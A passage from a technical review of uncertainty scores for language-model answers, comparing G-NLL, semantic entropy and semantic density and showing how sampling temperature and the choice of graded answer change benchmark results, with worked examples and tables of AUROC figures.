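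Researchers already used the maximum sequence probability, *p*(*y*\* | *x*), as a baseline before Aichberger and colleagues supplied the theoretical justification. They take its negative logarithm, which keeps the questions in the same order of uncertainty. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the name can mislead, because the software package LM-Polygraph also returns the negative logarithm but calls it "maximum sequence probability", so a high value means high uncertainty.

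Nobody can search every possible string for the most probable one, so Aichberger and colleagues substitute the greedy answer. The resulting score, G-NLL, is the negative log-likelihood of that answer:

$$\text{G-NLL}(x) = -\sum_t \ln \max_{y_t}\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

For the Australian question, greedy decoding produces "Canberra", which has probability 0.40, so G-NLL is 0.92. When greedy decoding fails to find the most probable output, the score is too high.

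The main practical advantage is that the model generates one answer instead of ten. Aichberger and colleagues also argue that the maximum is easier to estimate than the entropy. Finding an output close to the maximum only requires sampling one of the few most probable outputs. If these have a combined probability of 0.3, ten samples are enough with 95% confidence, according to their formula. Entropy averages over every output, including rare ones with extreme log-probabilities. If the log-probabilities span 20 units, estimating the entropy to within 0.5 takes about 2,950 samples under the corresponding formula. Both numbers are worst-case guarantees, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

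One simulation used a vocabulary of 20 tokens and sequences of four, which was small enough to calculate the exact values. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true maximum, but the entropy estimates varied substantially even with several samples.

### How G-NLL performed

Aichberger and colleagues tested the score on six models: the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (Natural Questions without the supplied passages) and SVAMP (elementary maths problems). The models answered once in short phrases and once in full sentences, and the scored answer was always the greedy one.

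The researchers compared G-NLL with five entropy measures, each based on ten samples. The entropy measures had one advantage because their sampling temperature was tuned for each dataset on separate questions, while G-NLL has nothing to tune. The researchers graded short answers both by word overlap with the reference answer and with a Llama model as judge, and graded full-sentence answers only with the judge. These three combinations of answer length and grading method, across six models, give 18 settings, each averaged over the three datasets.

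The average AUROC was 0.721 for G-NLL and 0.707 for the best sampling method, discrete semantic entropy, which uses only cluster shares. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 settings, and its lead was statistically significant in five of those. It scored lower than another method in all three settings with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model and in both settings where Falcon Mamba wrote full sentences.

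| Answers and grading, averaged over six models | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrases, judged by a model | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| Full sentences, judged by a model | 0.617 | 0.606 |

G-NLL's lead is small and depends on the dataset. The grading method and the answer format matter far more than the choice of score. On NQ-Open alone, discrete semantic entropy is marginally ahead, averaging 0.671 over 18 results to G-NLL's 0.669. If a user had rejected the least certain 20% of answers, the average accuracy of the rest would have been 72.9% with G-NLL and 72.0% with the best of the entropies. This is still a good result for G-NLL, because it matches a score that needs ten samples and a clustering step without using either.

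Aichberger and colleagues tested whether it matters that the output is the most probable one by varying the decoding method on TriviaQA. They generated a single output by sampling at several temperatures, by greedy decoding or by beam search, and used its negative log-likelihood as the uncertainty score. The greedy output gave a significantly higher AUROC than a sampled one, and beam search raised it slightly further. The theory predicts this, because greedy decoding and beam search come closer to the most probable output.

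The result is limited evidence about sampled answers, because the likelihood of a sampled output was used to predict whether the greedy answer was correct. The evaluation otherwise followed the main experiment, which graded the greedy answer. On question B, the score would be 0.51 if the sample was the top answer and 2.30 if it was one of the others, although the graded answer was the same. A sampled answer's likelihood might still predict that answer's own correctness well.

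Length normalisation made G-NLL worse in all 18 settings and lowered its average AUROC to 0.691. For the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model writing full sentences, the AUROC fell from 0.649 to 0.532. Aichberger and colleagues explain that most tokens in an answer are highly probable, so averaging dilutes the few uncertain, informative ones. Normalisation also has no basis in the zero-one derivation, which uses the probability of the complete output.

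Results from other studies are mixed. Ielanskyi and colleagues, from the same research group, found G-NLL among the top three methods in 37.5% of cases when labels were averaged over several judges, compared with 56.2% for length-normalised semantic entropy. Choosing the labelling rule most favourable to G-NLL raised its figure to 68.8%. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy beat the negative log-likelihood of a sequence on all four performance measures, both on TriviaQA and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The small lead in the original experiment therefore does not reliably predict results with other models and grading rules.

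Across different questions, more probable answers tend to be correct more often. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found this on most of six benchmarks, most strongly on mathematics problems. The main exception was a test of following formatting instructions, where models that had only been pretrained often showed the reverse. An answer's probability can therefore help predict whether it is correct, but changing the decoding settings to produce more probable outputs did not reliably improve accuracy.

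### Why the lead is hard to interpret

G-NLL differs from semantic entropy in more than its use of the zero-one score. It also uses exact token probabilities, where semantic entropy relies on ten samples, and it works on strings instead of meanings. A cleaner test of the scoring rule would compare semantic entropy with the maximum cluster probability, which is the probability of the most probable meaning, using the same samples and clusters for both. Aichberger and colleagues define this quantity but leave its study to future work. It would need several samples, so it would take more computation than G-NLL.

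A later experiment suggests that the sampling accounts for part of the gap. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) studied models that write commands for other software, where a mistake might delete data or transfer money. They graded the greedy command from each of eight models and computed the entropies from ten samples drawn at temperature 1. Over all the answerable tasks combined, G-NLL reached an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.72 for semantic entropy with commands clustered by exact wording. Clustering the commands by their parsed structure, which ignores the order of the arguments, raised the AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.74.

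The models gave most tokens such high probability that the samples often differed little. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions. When all ten samples mean the same thing, the estimated entropy is 0, even if some token probabilities are low. With a sampling temperature of 1.5 or with 30 samples, semantic entropy did as well as G-NLL or slightly better on the answerable tasks. It still did clearly worse when the test also included requests that the available functions couldn't fulfil. Much of G-NLL's advantage on the answerable tasks therefore seems to arise because ten samples give only a coarse estimate of entropy.

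### Strings and meanings

An answer's chance of being correct depends on the probability of its meaning across all wordings, but G-NLL measures the probability of only one wording. For the Australian question, the greedy string "Canberra" has a probability of 0.40, while its meaning has a probability of 0.60. Suppose the model has three possible answers to another question, each with only one wording, and their probabilities are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. G-NLL is lower for this second question because 0.45 is greater than 0.40, but the top answer is less likely to be correct because its meaning has a probability of 0.45 rather than 0.60.

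The most probable string may even have a different meaning from the most probable cluster. Suppose another model gives these probabilities:

| Answer as written | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 | Sydney |
| Canberra | 0.25 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 | Canberra |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | Melbourne |

Greedy decoding answers "Sydney", although Canberra has 60% of the probability. The maximum sequence probability is 0.30 and the maximum cluster probability is 0.60. If the experimenter grades the greedy answer, its chance of being correct under the assumptions is 0.30, and the maximum cluster probability is double that. If the experimenter grades the answer with the most support among the samples, the chance is 0.60, and G-NLL overstates the risk. The exact predictor for a greedy answer is the total probability of its cluster,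 which may differ from both maxima.

Variation in form also affects calibration. Ye and colleagues found that the probabilities behind G-NLL were mostly lower than the accuracy, partly because the score drops when the model is uncertain about details such as the type of quotation mark. Counting only the tokens that affect what the command does reduced the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, but a test across models showed no systematic advantage.

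### When calibration fails

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that max *p* equals the chance of being correct. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often its answer was correct. They ran more than 650 such experiments on trivia and mathematics with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or sentence.

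Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. If a model's most likely meanings had a probability of 70% but were correct only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from them would lower the training loss. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed. Reinforcement learning and similar methods reward good answers rather than accurate probabilities, and many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

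The models were also poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Base models then became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was almost always correct even when only a modest share of samples agreed on it.

Miscalibration can leave the ranking of answers intact. If top answers with a probability of 0.9 are correct 70% of the time and those with 0.6 are correct 50% of the time, the order is still right and the AUROC is unaffected. But miscalibration can distort the ranking when the error differs between kinds of question. For example, reasoning problems whose top answers appear in 40% of samples but are nearly always right would rank below trivia questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

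None of these scores fixes that last case, which the Turkish question also illustrates. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, mean semantic entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

The sum of squares, Σ*p*², depends on the probabilities of all the meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues' main test checked only the probability of the top one. The sum also rests on the assumption that only one meaning is correct, so it is just 0.25 for the Jupiter question, even though every moon the model names is right.

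### The answer that G-NLL fits

Even where the assumptions hold, the published comparison favours G-NLL because the experimenters graded the greedy answer, and G-NLL is that answer's negative log-probability. Entropy has no such connection. A lead under these conditions supports using G-NLL for greedy answers, but it doesn't show that G-NLL is the better measure of uncertainty about the question. The calculation for A and B shows that the order of the two scores can reverse when sampled answers are the target. Changing the sampling temperature changes how often the model gives each answer, and so changes the target again.

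The maximum probability is a property of the whole distribution, so it is a question-level score. It equals answer-specific confidence only when the scored answer is the most probable one. On question B, max *p* is 0.6 whichever answer is scored. This is the right confidence for the top answer, but six times too high for any of the other four. G-NLL behaves the same way. If an application shows a user a sampled answer with a G-NLL value, the value applies to the greedy answer, which may differ from the one shown.

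## Choosing the answer to be scored: greedy, low-temperature or sampled

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, each a single token, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1, and that these probabilities are calibrated. A temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the experimenter generates the scored answer at temperature τ, its chance of being correct is

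$$P_\tau(\text{correct}) = \sum_c p(c)\,q_\tau(c), \qquad q_\tau(c) = \frac{p(c)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} p(c')^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the model picks the three answers with probabilities 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.5 × 0.658 + 0.3 × 0.237 + 0.2 × 0.105, which is about 0.42.

| Temperature of the scored answer | Chance of picking the top answer | Chance of being correct | Labels that differ on a rerun |
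|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Limit of 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0.50 | 0% |

If the experimenter draws the reference samples at temperature 1, the entropy is 1.03 in every row, while the accuracy it is supposed to predict rises from 0.38 to 0.50.

Switching from greedy to sampled answers changes more labels than the difference in accuracy suggests. Out of 1,000 such questions, the greedy answer is correct on 500 and an answer sampled at temperature 1 is correct on 380. The switch turns 250 correct labels into incorrect ones, because the sampled answer differs from the greedy one on half of the 500. It also turns 130 incorrect labels into correct ones, where the sample is a less probable answer that is right. In total, 380 labels change, while the number of correct answers falls by 120.

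These changes can determine which uncertainty method performs better. In the previous section's invented examples, question A had two answers with probability 0.5 each, and question B had one with probability 0.6 and four with 0.1 each. The scored answer to A is correct half the time at any temperature. The scored answer to B is correct with probability 0.40 at temperature 1, 0.55 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 when it is chosen greedily. A is therefore more likely to be answered correctly above a temperature of about 0.65, as entropy predicts, and B is more likely to be below it, as max *p* predicts. On a test set with equal numbers of questions like A and B, entropy has an AUROC of 0.55 at temperature 1, 0.475 at temperature 0.5 and 0.45 with greedy answers.

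A lower temperature doesn't always make the scored answer more accurate, even with calibrated meanings. In the earlier example, "Sydney" was the most probable string at 0.30, while three wordings of Canberra shared a probability of 0.60. If each string starts with a different token and its continuation is certain, the chance of a correct answer is 0.46 at temperature 1, 0.35 at temperature 0.1 and 0.30 for the greedy answer. Lowering the temperature favours the single wording of Sydney because each wording of Canberra is less probable on its own.

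### What published tests grade

Studies differ widely in how they produce the scored answer. Some test scores computed from a single output, so they need no reference samples. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compares such scores across nine deterministic decoding methods. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares the token probabilities of a greedy answer with the model's stated confidence in it. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison of methods, which covers eleven tasks.

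| Study | Scored answer | Reference samples |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, 2023 | One answer from beam search with five beams | Ten at temperature 0.5, the best of several tried |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2024 | One answer sampled at temperature 0.1 | Ten at temperature 1, without the least probable tokens |
| Vashurin and colleagues, 2024 | One output per question, with generation settings left to the code | Settings left to the code |
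| Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025 | One output from each of nine decoding methods | None |
| Lamb and colleagues, 2026 | The greedy answer, or up to four answers from the top cluster | Ten at temperature 1, 0.5 or a fitted value |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | The greedy command | Ten at temperature 1 |
| Kim and Kang, 2026 | The greedy answer | None |

Short descriptions of these protocols can mislead. Lamb and colleagues write that Kuhn and colleagues graded a greedy answer, but the appendix to Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 paper specifies beam search with random sampling turned on. Someone who repeated the experiment from Lamb and colleagues' description would grade different answers, and a second run of the original procedure might also produce different ones.

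Farquhar and colleagues treat their answer at temperature 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer. Their reference samples don't quite follow the model's distribution at temperature 1, because two filters restrict each token. It must be among the 50 most probable tokens, and it must belong to the smallest group with a combined probability of at least 0.9. In the Australian example, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "It" together have a probability of 0.93 as first tokens. The second filter would therefore exclude "Melbourne", which has a probability of 0.07, and lower the entropy.

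The missing setting matters most for LM-Polygraph's simplest score, which Vashurin and colleagues write as U(*x*) = 1 − P(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the model's output. This is a question-level score, as the notation suggests, if *y* is the greedy answer, but an answer-specific confidence with its sign reversed if *y* is a random sample. Readers have to look in the code to find out which one the benchmark tested.

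Sequence probability did better than semantic entropy on short outputs but worse on long ones. Vashurin and colleagues measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for rejecting the worst outputs first. On outputs of one or two characters, sequence probability scored 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.64. On outputs of 139 to 210 characters, sequence probability scored 0.38 and semantic entropy 0.68. The short and long outputs came from different tasks, so length may not explain the whole reversal.

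Hashimoto and colleagues found that changing the decoding method could make the score nearly useless. For one Llama 2 model on TriviaQA, the ratio for sequence probability was 0.63 with greedy decoding and 0.64 with contrastive search, which discourages repetition. It fell to 0.16 with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a large model rates more highly than a small one does. But contrastive decoding beat greedy decoding for the same model on translation from German. Each method changed both the output and the probabilities behind its score, so the experiment can't separate the effects of new labels and new scores.

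### Three different temperatures

The word "temperature" can refer to three settings in one experiment. The answer temperature controls how the model generates the scored answer, so it affects the labels. The reference temperature controls how the model generates the extra samples, so it affects the uncertainty score. The recalibration temperature adjusts the probabilities to match observed accuracy and requires no new answers.

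For the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, lowering only the reference temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 1.03 to 0.85, but the greedy answer still has a 50% chance of being correct. Recalibration, by contrast, is used when the model's probabilities are wrong. If top answers with a probability of 0.5 were correct only 42% of the time, a recalibration temperature of 2 would change the three probabilities to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

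Dividing all token scores by the same number leaves the greedy answer unchanged and can't reorder single-token answers to one question, but it can change how questions rank by confidence. At a recalibration temperature of 2, the largest probability for question B falls from 0.60 to 0.38, while that for A stays at 0.50, so A replaces B as the question with the higher confidence. Recalibration can therefore change the AUROC as well as the calibration error.

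Researchers disagree about how much the reference temperature matters. Kuhn and colleagues found that raising it made the samples more varied but less accurate, and that semantic entropy predicted errors best at 0.5 on both TriviaQA and CoQA. They note that earlier work computed its entropy baseline at temperature 1, which would have made the baseline look considerably weaker. A new method with a tuned temperature can therefore beat a baseline with an untuned temperature without being a better measure.

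High temperatures also make clustering less accurate. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers on CoQA were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 clustering decisions by hand and found only 61% correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. Too little variety also reduces performance. The AUROC was 0.735 when they drew the reference samples with a randomised beam search, which concentrates on the most probable strings, and 0.758 with ordinary sampling.

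Farquhar and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2023 paper, later reported that semantic entropy was not particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme. Their filters may partly explain this, because removing improbable tokens has some of the same effect as lowering the temperature.

### Fitted and fixed temperatures

Lamb and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted to data works better than the usual 1 and 0.5. They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and supplied the passage only for SQuAD. For each model and dataset, they fitted one temperature on questions separate from the test questions by minimising a loss over the tokens of the correct answers. The model then generated ten answers to each test question at that temperature. They repeated the whole procedure four times.

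They graded the results in two ways. One used the greedy answer, and the other took up to four random answers from the cluster with the highest confidence and counted the question as correct if any matched the reference answer. The following AUROCs are for the Qwen model, with semantic entropy computed from the share of samples in each cluster.

| Dataset | Scored answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
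|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Greedy | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| TriviaQA | Top cluster | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | Greedy | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| Natural Questions | Top cluster | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | Greedy | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |
| SQuAD | Top cluster | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 |

The comparison is cleaner for greedy answers, because temperature doesn't change those answers or their labels. On TriviaQA, moving from temperature 1 to 0.5 adds 0.078 to the AUROC and fitting the temperature adds another 0.016, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding temperature 1. On SQuAD, fitting the temperature adds almost as much as the move from 1 to 0.5. This version of entropy uses only sample counts, so the gain must come from drawing a different set of answers rather than from better probabilities for the same ones.

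Lamb and colleagues' conclusion that fitting the temperature consistently improves semantic entropy is slightly too strong. They report entropies based on four ways of assigning confidence to clusters, which gives 24 comparisons for Qwen across the three datasets and two kinds of scored answer. The fitted temperature beat a temperature of 0.5 in 21 of them, and all three exceptions were on Natural Questions.

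In one exception, the better temperature depended on which answer was scored. The researchers tested confidence based on length-normalised likelihoods on Natural Questions. When they graded the top cluster, the fitted temperature had an AUROC of 0.795, against 0.752 for a temperature of 0.5. When they graded the greedy answer instead, the fitted temperature had the lower AUROC, at 0.737 against 0.745. They drew the reference samples in the same way for both tests, so the reversal came from the choice of scored answer.

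They also recommend answering from the top cluster, which generally gave higher AUROCs than greedy decoding. This makes sense because the answer then comes from the same distribution as the samples used to compute the entropy. But top-cluster grading is also more lenient, since it gives a question up to four chances to be correct, while greedy decoding gives it only one. Grading one random member of the top cluster would show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of answer.

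### Which string gets the probability

Even when the scored answer is fixed, an experimenter can mistakenly compute the probability of a different string. Kim and Kang tested what happens when the dataset's correct answer replaces the model's own. They ran five instruction-tuned models on each of four question-answering datasets. Each model wrote a greedy answer and stated a probability that the answer was correct. The token score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

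If the model answers "Sydney", for instance, the substitution gives the probability of "Canberra" while the label still marks "Sydney" as wrong. Kim and Kang say this violates their alignment rule, which requires the label, the token score and the stated confidence to refer to the same answer.

Scoring the correct string instead of the model's own answer made the token score look better at ranking answers. Under the prompt that produced the answers, the average AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The correct string's average score was 0.460 when the model answered correctly and 0.105 when it didn't. For the model's own answers, the averages were much closer together, at 0.833 and 0.658. The improvement has no practical use, because people who need a confidence score don't already have the correct answer.

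The same substitution changed which kind of confidence had the higher AUROC in 7 of the 20 combinations under the original prompt, and in 4 of the 20 when the prompt contained only the question. It also changed the difference in calibration error between the token score and stated confidence, by an average of 0.224 under the original prompt and 0.054 with the question alone. Some of the AUROC reversals may be noise, because these counts ignore statistical uncertainty.

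The surrounding prompt affected the ranking even more than the choice of string did. Kim and Kang kept the model's answer, its label and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability under different prompts. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 with the question alone and 0.757 under the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the 95% intervals supported a different method as better under each prompt.

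Most of this shift came from the instruction to give a short guess and nothing else. The request for a probability barely affected the ranking. An answer produced by greedy decoding under one prompt may be improbable under another, where the model would have replied in a full sentence. The answer's probability then partly measures how well its format fits the prompt, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

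Recalibration didn't transfer between prompts either. Kim and Kang fitted a curve that converts token scores into probabilities of being correct. When they applied a curve fitted under the original prompt to scores from the question alone, the Brier score was on average 0.124 higher than with a curve fitted to those scores. Anyone setting a rejection threshold should therefore do so under the prompt that the system will use.

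### The case for each choice

Greedy decoding gives each question one answer and one label, so other researchers can grade the same answers. It also matches systems that must give the same reply to the same input. Hashimoto and colleagues studied only deterministic methods for this reason, citing safety-critical fields such as finance.

Greedy answers are reproducible only if the prompt stays fixed. When Kim and Kang asked for a short guess with and without a probability, the two greedy answers differed on 59.5% of questions, though sometimes only in wording. Greedy grading also suits scores such as G-NLL, but it can't be used with a commercial model that ignores the temperature setting.

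Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 is close to greedy decoding for short answers, but the small chance of departing from it at each token adds up over longer ones. In the opening example, the model picks something other than the top token 0.6% of the time. An answer with twenty such choices would differ from the greedy one about 12% of the time. Most tokens in a real sentence are much more predictable, so the example is close to a worst case. Still, there is little reason to prefer this setting when greedy decoding is available, unless the deployed system runs at a temperature of 0.1.

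Grading sampled answers is the right test for a system that shows users sampled answers. Grading greedy answers instead will usually overestimate the system's accuracy and may lead an experimenter to choose the wrong uncertainty score, as with questions A and B. However, sampling makes the labels noisy, and in the opening example 44% of them would differ on a second run at temperature 1. Averages over many questions are much more stable than single labels, but measuring small differences between methods reliably takes repeated runs.

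Answering from the largest cluster suits a system that already generates several answers and returns the most common one. It keeps a probable meaning from being passed over because its probability is split among several wordings. For a system that would otherwise generate one answer, it multiplies the computation needed for every reply.

Grading several samples per question estimates expected accuracy, the natural target for a question-level score. It is also the only one of these designs that lets an evaluator compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Ten samples for each of 1,000 questions require 10,000 labels instead of 1,000.

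Labelling one answer per meaning cluster would require far fewer labels, provided the clusters are accurate. Kuhn and colleagues report that ten samples contained an average of 1.89 meanings on TriviaQA questions that their largest model answered correctly, and 3.89 on those it got wrong. Weighted by the model's accuracy of 50.6%, these figures average about 2.9 labels per question. The same calculation gives about 1.4 for CoQA, so most CoQA questions must have only one meaning among the ten samples. Those questions couldn't be used to compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

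## Scores computed for a particular answer

In the Australian example, the model writes "It's Canberra" with probability 0.20 and "Sydney" with probability 0.28. The correct answer therefore scores lower than the wrong one when each is scored by the probability of its own wording, even though the model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.60. Semantic entropy takes all the wordings into account but gives both answers the same score. A useful answer-specific confidence score has to include the support for "It's Canberra" from other answers that mean the same thing, and still be different for "Sydney".

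### Semantic density

Semantic density, the measure that Qiu and Miikkulainen propose, compares the answer with a set of distinct reference answers *s*₁ to *s*_M. The score for an answer *s* is

$$SD(s \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(s_i \mid x)\,K(s, s_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(s_i \mid x)}$$

The kernel *K* measures how close two answers are in meaning. It is 1 if they are equivalent, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 0 if they contradict each other. The score is an average of these values that gives more weight to more probable reference answers.

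The name comes from density estimation, which estimates how tightly data points cluster around a given spot. Qiu and Miikkulainen treat answers as points in a space where the squared distance is 0 between equivalent answers, 0.5 between unrelated ones and 1 between contradictory ones, and they set *K* to 1 minus that squared distance. They use a small entailment model to estimate the probability of each relation, without ever computing the points. *K* is then the probability that the answers are equivalent plus half the probability that they are unrelated. If the model assigns 80% to contradiction and 20% to unrelatedness, *K* is 0.1.

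| Reference answer | Probability | *K* for "Canberra" | *K* for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |
| Melbourne | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The reference probabilities add up to 0.95. "Canberra" has a semantic density of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, and "Sydney" has 0.28/0.95, or 0.29. "It's Canberra" also gets 0.63, so the score no longer depends on the wording. When every *K* is 0 or 1, as here, semantic density is the share of the references' total probability that belongs to references with the same meaning as the answer.

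Because unrelated answers get a value of 0.5, an answer can score higher than another even though no reference supports it. If the model replies "It's a large country" and the entailment model classifies this as unrelated to all four references, the reply's semantic density is 0.5, compared with 0.29 for "Sydney". Semantic density always lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't a probability of being correct.

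The experiments also replaced each answer's probability with its length-normalised version, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. "It's Canberra" has three tokens, so its weight rises from 0.20 to just under 0.6, above the 0.40 of the one-token answer "Canberra". The two densities become 0.74 and 0.21. Their order is the same here, but a wrong meaning that the model tends to express in longer phrases would also gain weight.

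The formula uses token probabilities as weights, so it needs each reference answer only once. Qiu and Miikkulainen therefore generated ten references with diverse beam search, which looks for answers that are probable but different from one another. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason for using beam search with other agreement-based scores, which is that ordinary sampling tends to produce duplicates on short questions, and the resulting scores vary considerably from run to run. If a commercial model's token probabilities aren't available, counts of repeated samples can replace them in the formula, but this takes many more samples.

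Qiu and Miikkulainen tested the score on seven models, from Mistral 7B to Mixtral 8x22B, and on four datasets, including SciQ, a set of science questions. The following AUROCs are averages over the seven models.

| Dataset | Semantic density | Similarity score of Lin, Trivedi and Sun | Length-normalised likelihood | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.780 | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.618 |
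| TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.794 | 0.770 | 0.676 |
| SciQ | 0.768 | 0.721 | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Natural Questions | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.580 |

Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The similarity score, which ignores token probabilities, was highest in the other two, where Qiu and Miikkulainen found that the model's sequence probabilities were badly calibrated. On Natural Questions the two scores are practically tied, so the token probabilities added very little there.

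The large gap to semantic entropy has at least two causes besides the quality of the scores. First, they graded every distinct answer among the ten, which puts any question-level score at a disadvantage. Second, the references came from beam search, and Kuhn and colleagues had found that semantic entropy does better with ordinary samples.

A second experiment removes comparisons between answers to the same question. Diverse beam search generates answers in groups, from nearly greedy to more unusual. Qiu and Miikkulainen computed a separate AUROC for each group, so each test contained one answer per question. Semantic density performed consistently well across the groups, while the other scores were either worse throughout or unstable. Its lead therefore doesn't come only from comparing answers to the same question.

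Reducing the number of references to as few as four usually lowered performance only slightly, and would cut the computation by more than half. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer reached a threshold. As this threshold rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the AUROC of semantic density generally increased, while the AUROC of most other scores fell.

### When the graded answer is missing from the samples

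Semantic density can score an answer that isn't among its references because it compares the answer with each of them, whereas entropy includes no such comparison. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Confidence-Aware Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation*, measured how often the problem arises and how it affects the usual test.

In one study, researchers generated a greedy answer for grading and, separately, five to forty reference samples. They counted the greedy answer as covered if its word overlap with at least one sample exceeded a threshold. With Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B on CoQA and TriviaQA, many greedy answers weren't covered, and drawing 20 or 40 samples did little to increase coverage.

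Sampling error can't easily explain a rate this high. An answer with a 10% chance of being drawn would be absent from all forty independent samples only 1.5% of the time. Some uncovered answers may be improbable as complete strings even though each token was the most probable at its step. Others may mean the same thing as a sample but share too few words with it, which often happens when one is a single word and the other is a full sentence.

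The researchers then computed the AUROC of semantic entropy separately for covered and uncovered answers.

| Model and dataset | Samples | Greedy answer covered | Greedy answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, CoQA | 10 | 0.739 | 0.534 |
| Falcon 7B, CoQA | 20 | 0.712 | 0.666 |
| Falcon 7B, TriviaQA | 5 | 0.712 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B, CoQA | 10 | 0.772 | 0.383 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 5 | 0.749 | 0.510 |
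| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 20 | 0.766 | 0.462 |

An AUROC of 0.383 means that wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones. This can happen when the samples agree with one another but not with the graded answer. If all ten samples are "Canberra" and the greedy answer is "Sydney", the entropy is 0, but the agreement is evidence against "Sydney".

The drop varies widely. It is 0.389 for Mistral 7B on CoQA and 0.046 for Falcon 7B on the same dataset with 20 samples.

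Missing answers may explain only part of the drop. A question's greedy answer is more likely to be missing from the samples when the samples vary a lot, so the questions with missing answers probably have a narrower range of entropies, which makes them harder to rank by entropy. A fairer test keeps the questions the same and changes only the calculation.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues did this by adding the graded answer to the samples before computing the entropy. If it resembled an existing cluster closely enough, it joined that cluster, and otherwise it formed a new one. In the Australian example, the ten samples have an entropy of 0.90. Adding one more answer changes this as follows:

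| Answer added | Cluster sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7, 3, 1 | 0.86 |
| Sydney | 6, 4, 1 | 0.92 |
| Melbourne | 6, 3, 2 | 0.99 |
| Perth | 6, 3, 1, 1 | 1.12 |

The entropy is now specific to each answer, and it ranks the answers in the right order. Averaged over the models and five datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.663 to 0.773. The benefit depends heavily on the model. On CoQA with ten samples, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.833 for Mistral 7B but stayed at about 0.75 for Falcon 7B.

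The remedy is only partial, because the other ten answers still dominate the calculation. If all ten samples are "Canberra" and the graded answer is "Sydney", the entropy rises only from 0 to 0.30. That is much lower than the 0.86 for "Canberra" in the table, although seven of the eleven answers there match the graded answer and here only the graded answer itself is "Sydney". The share of samples that agree with the graded answer would rank these two correctly.

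### Combining the graded answer with the entropy

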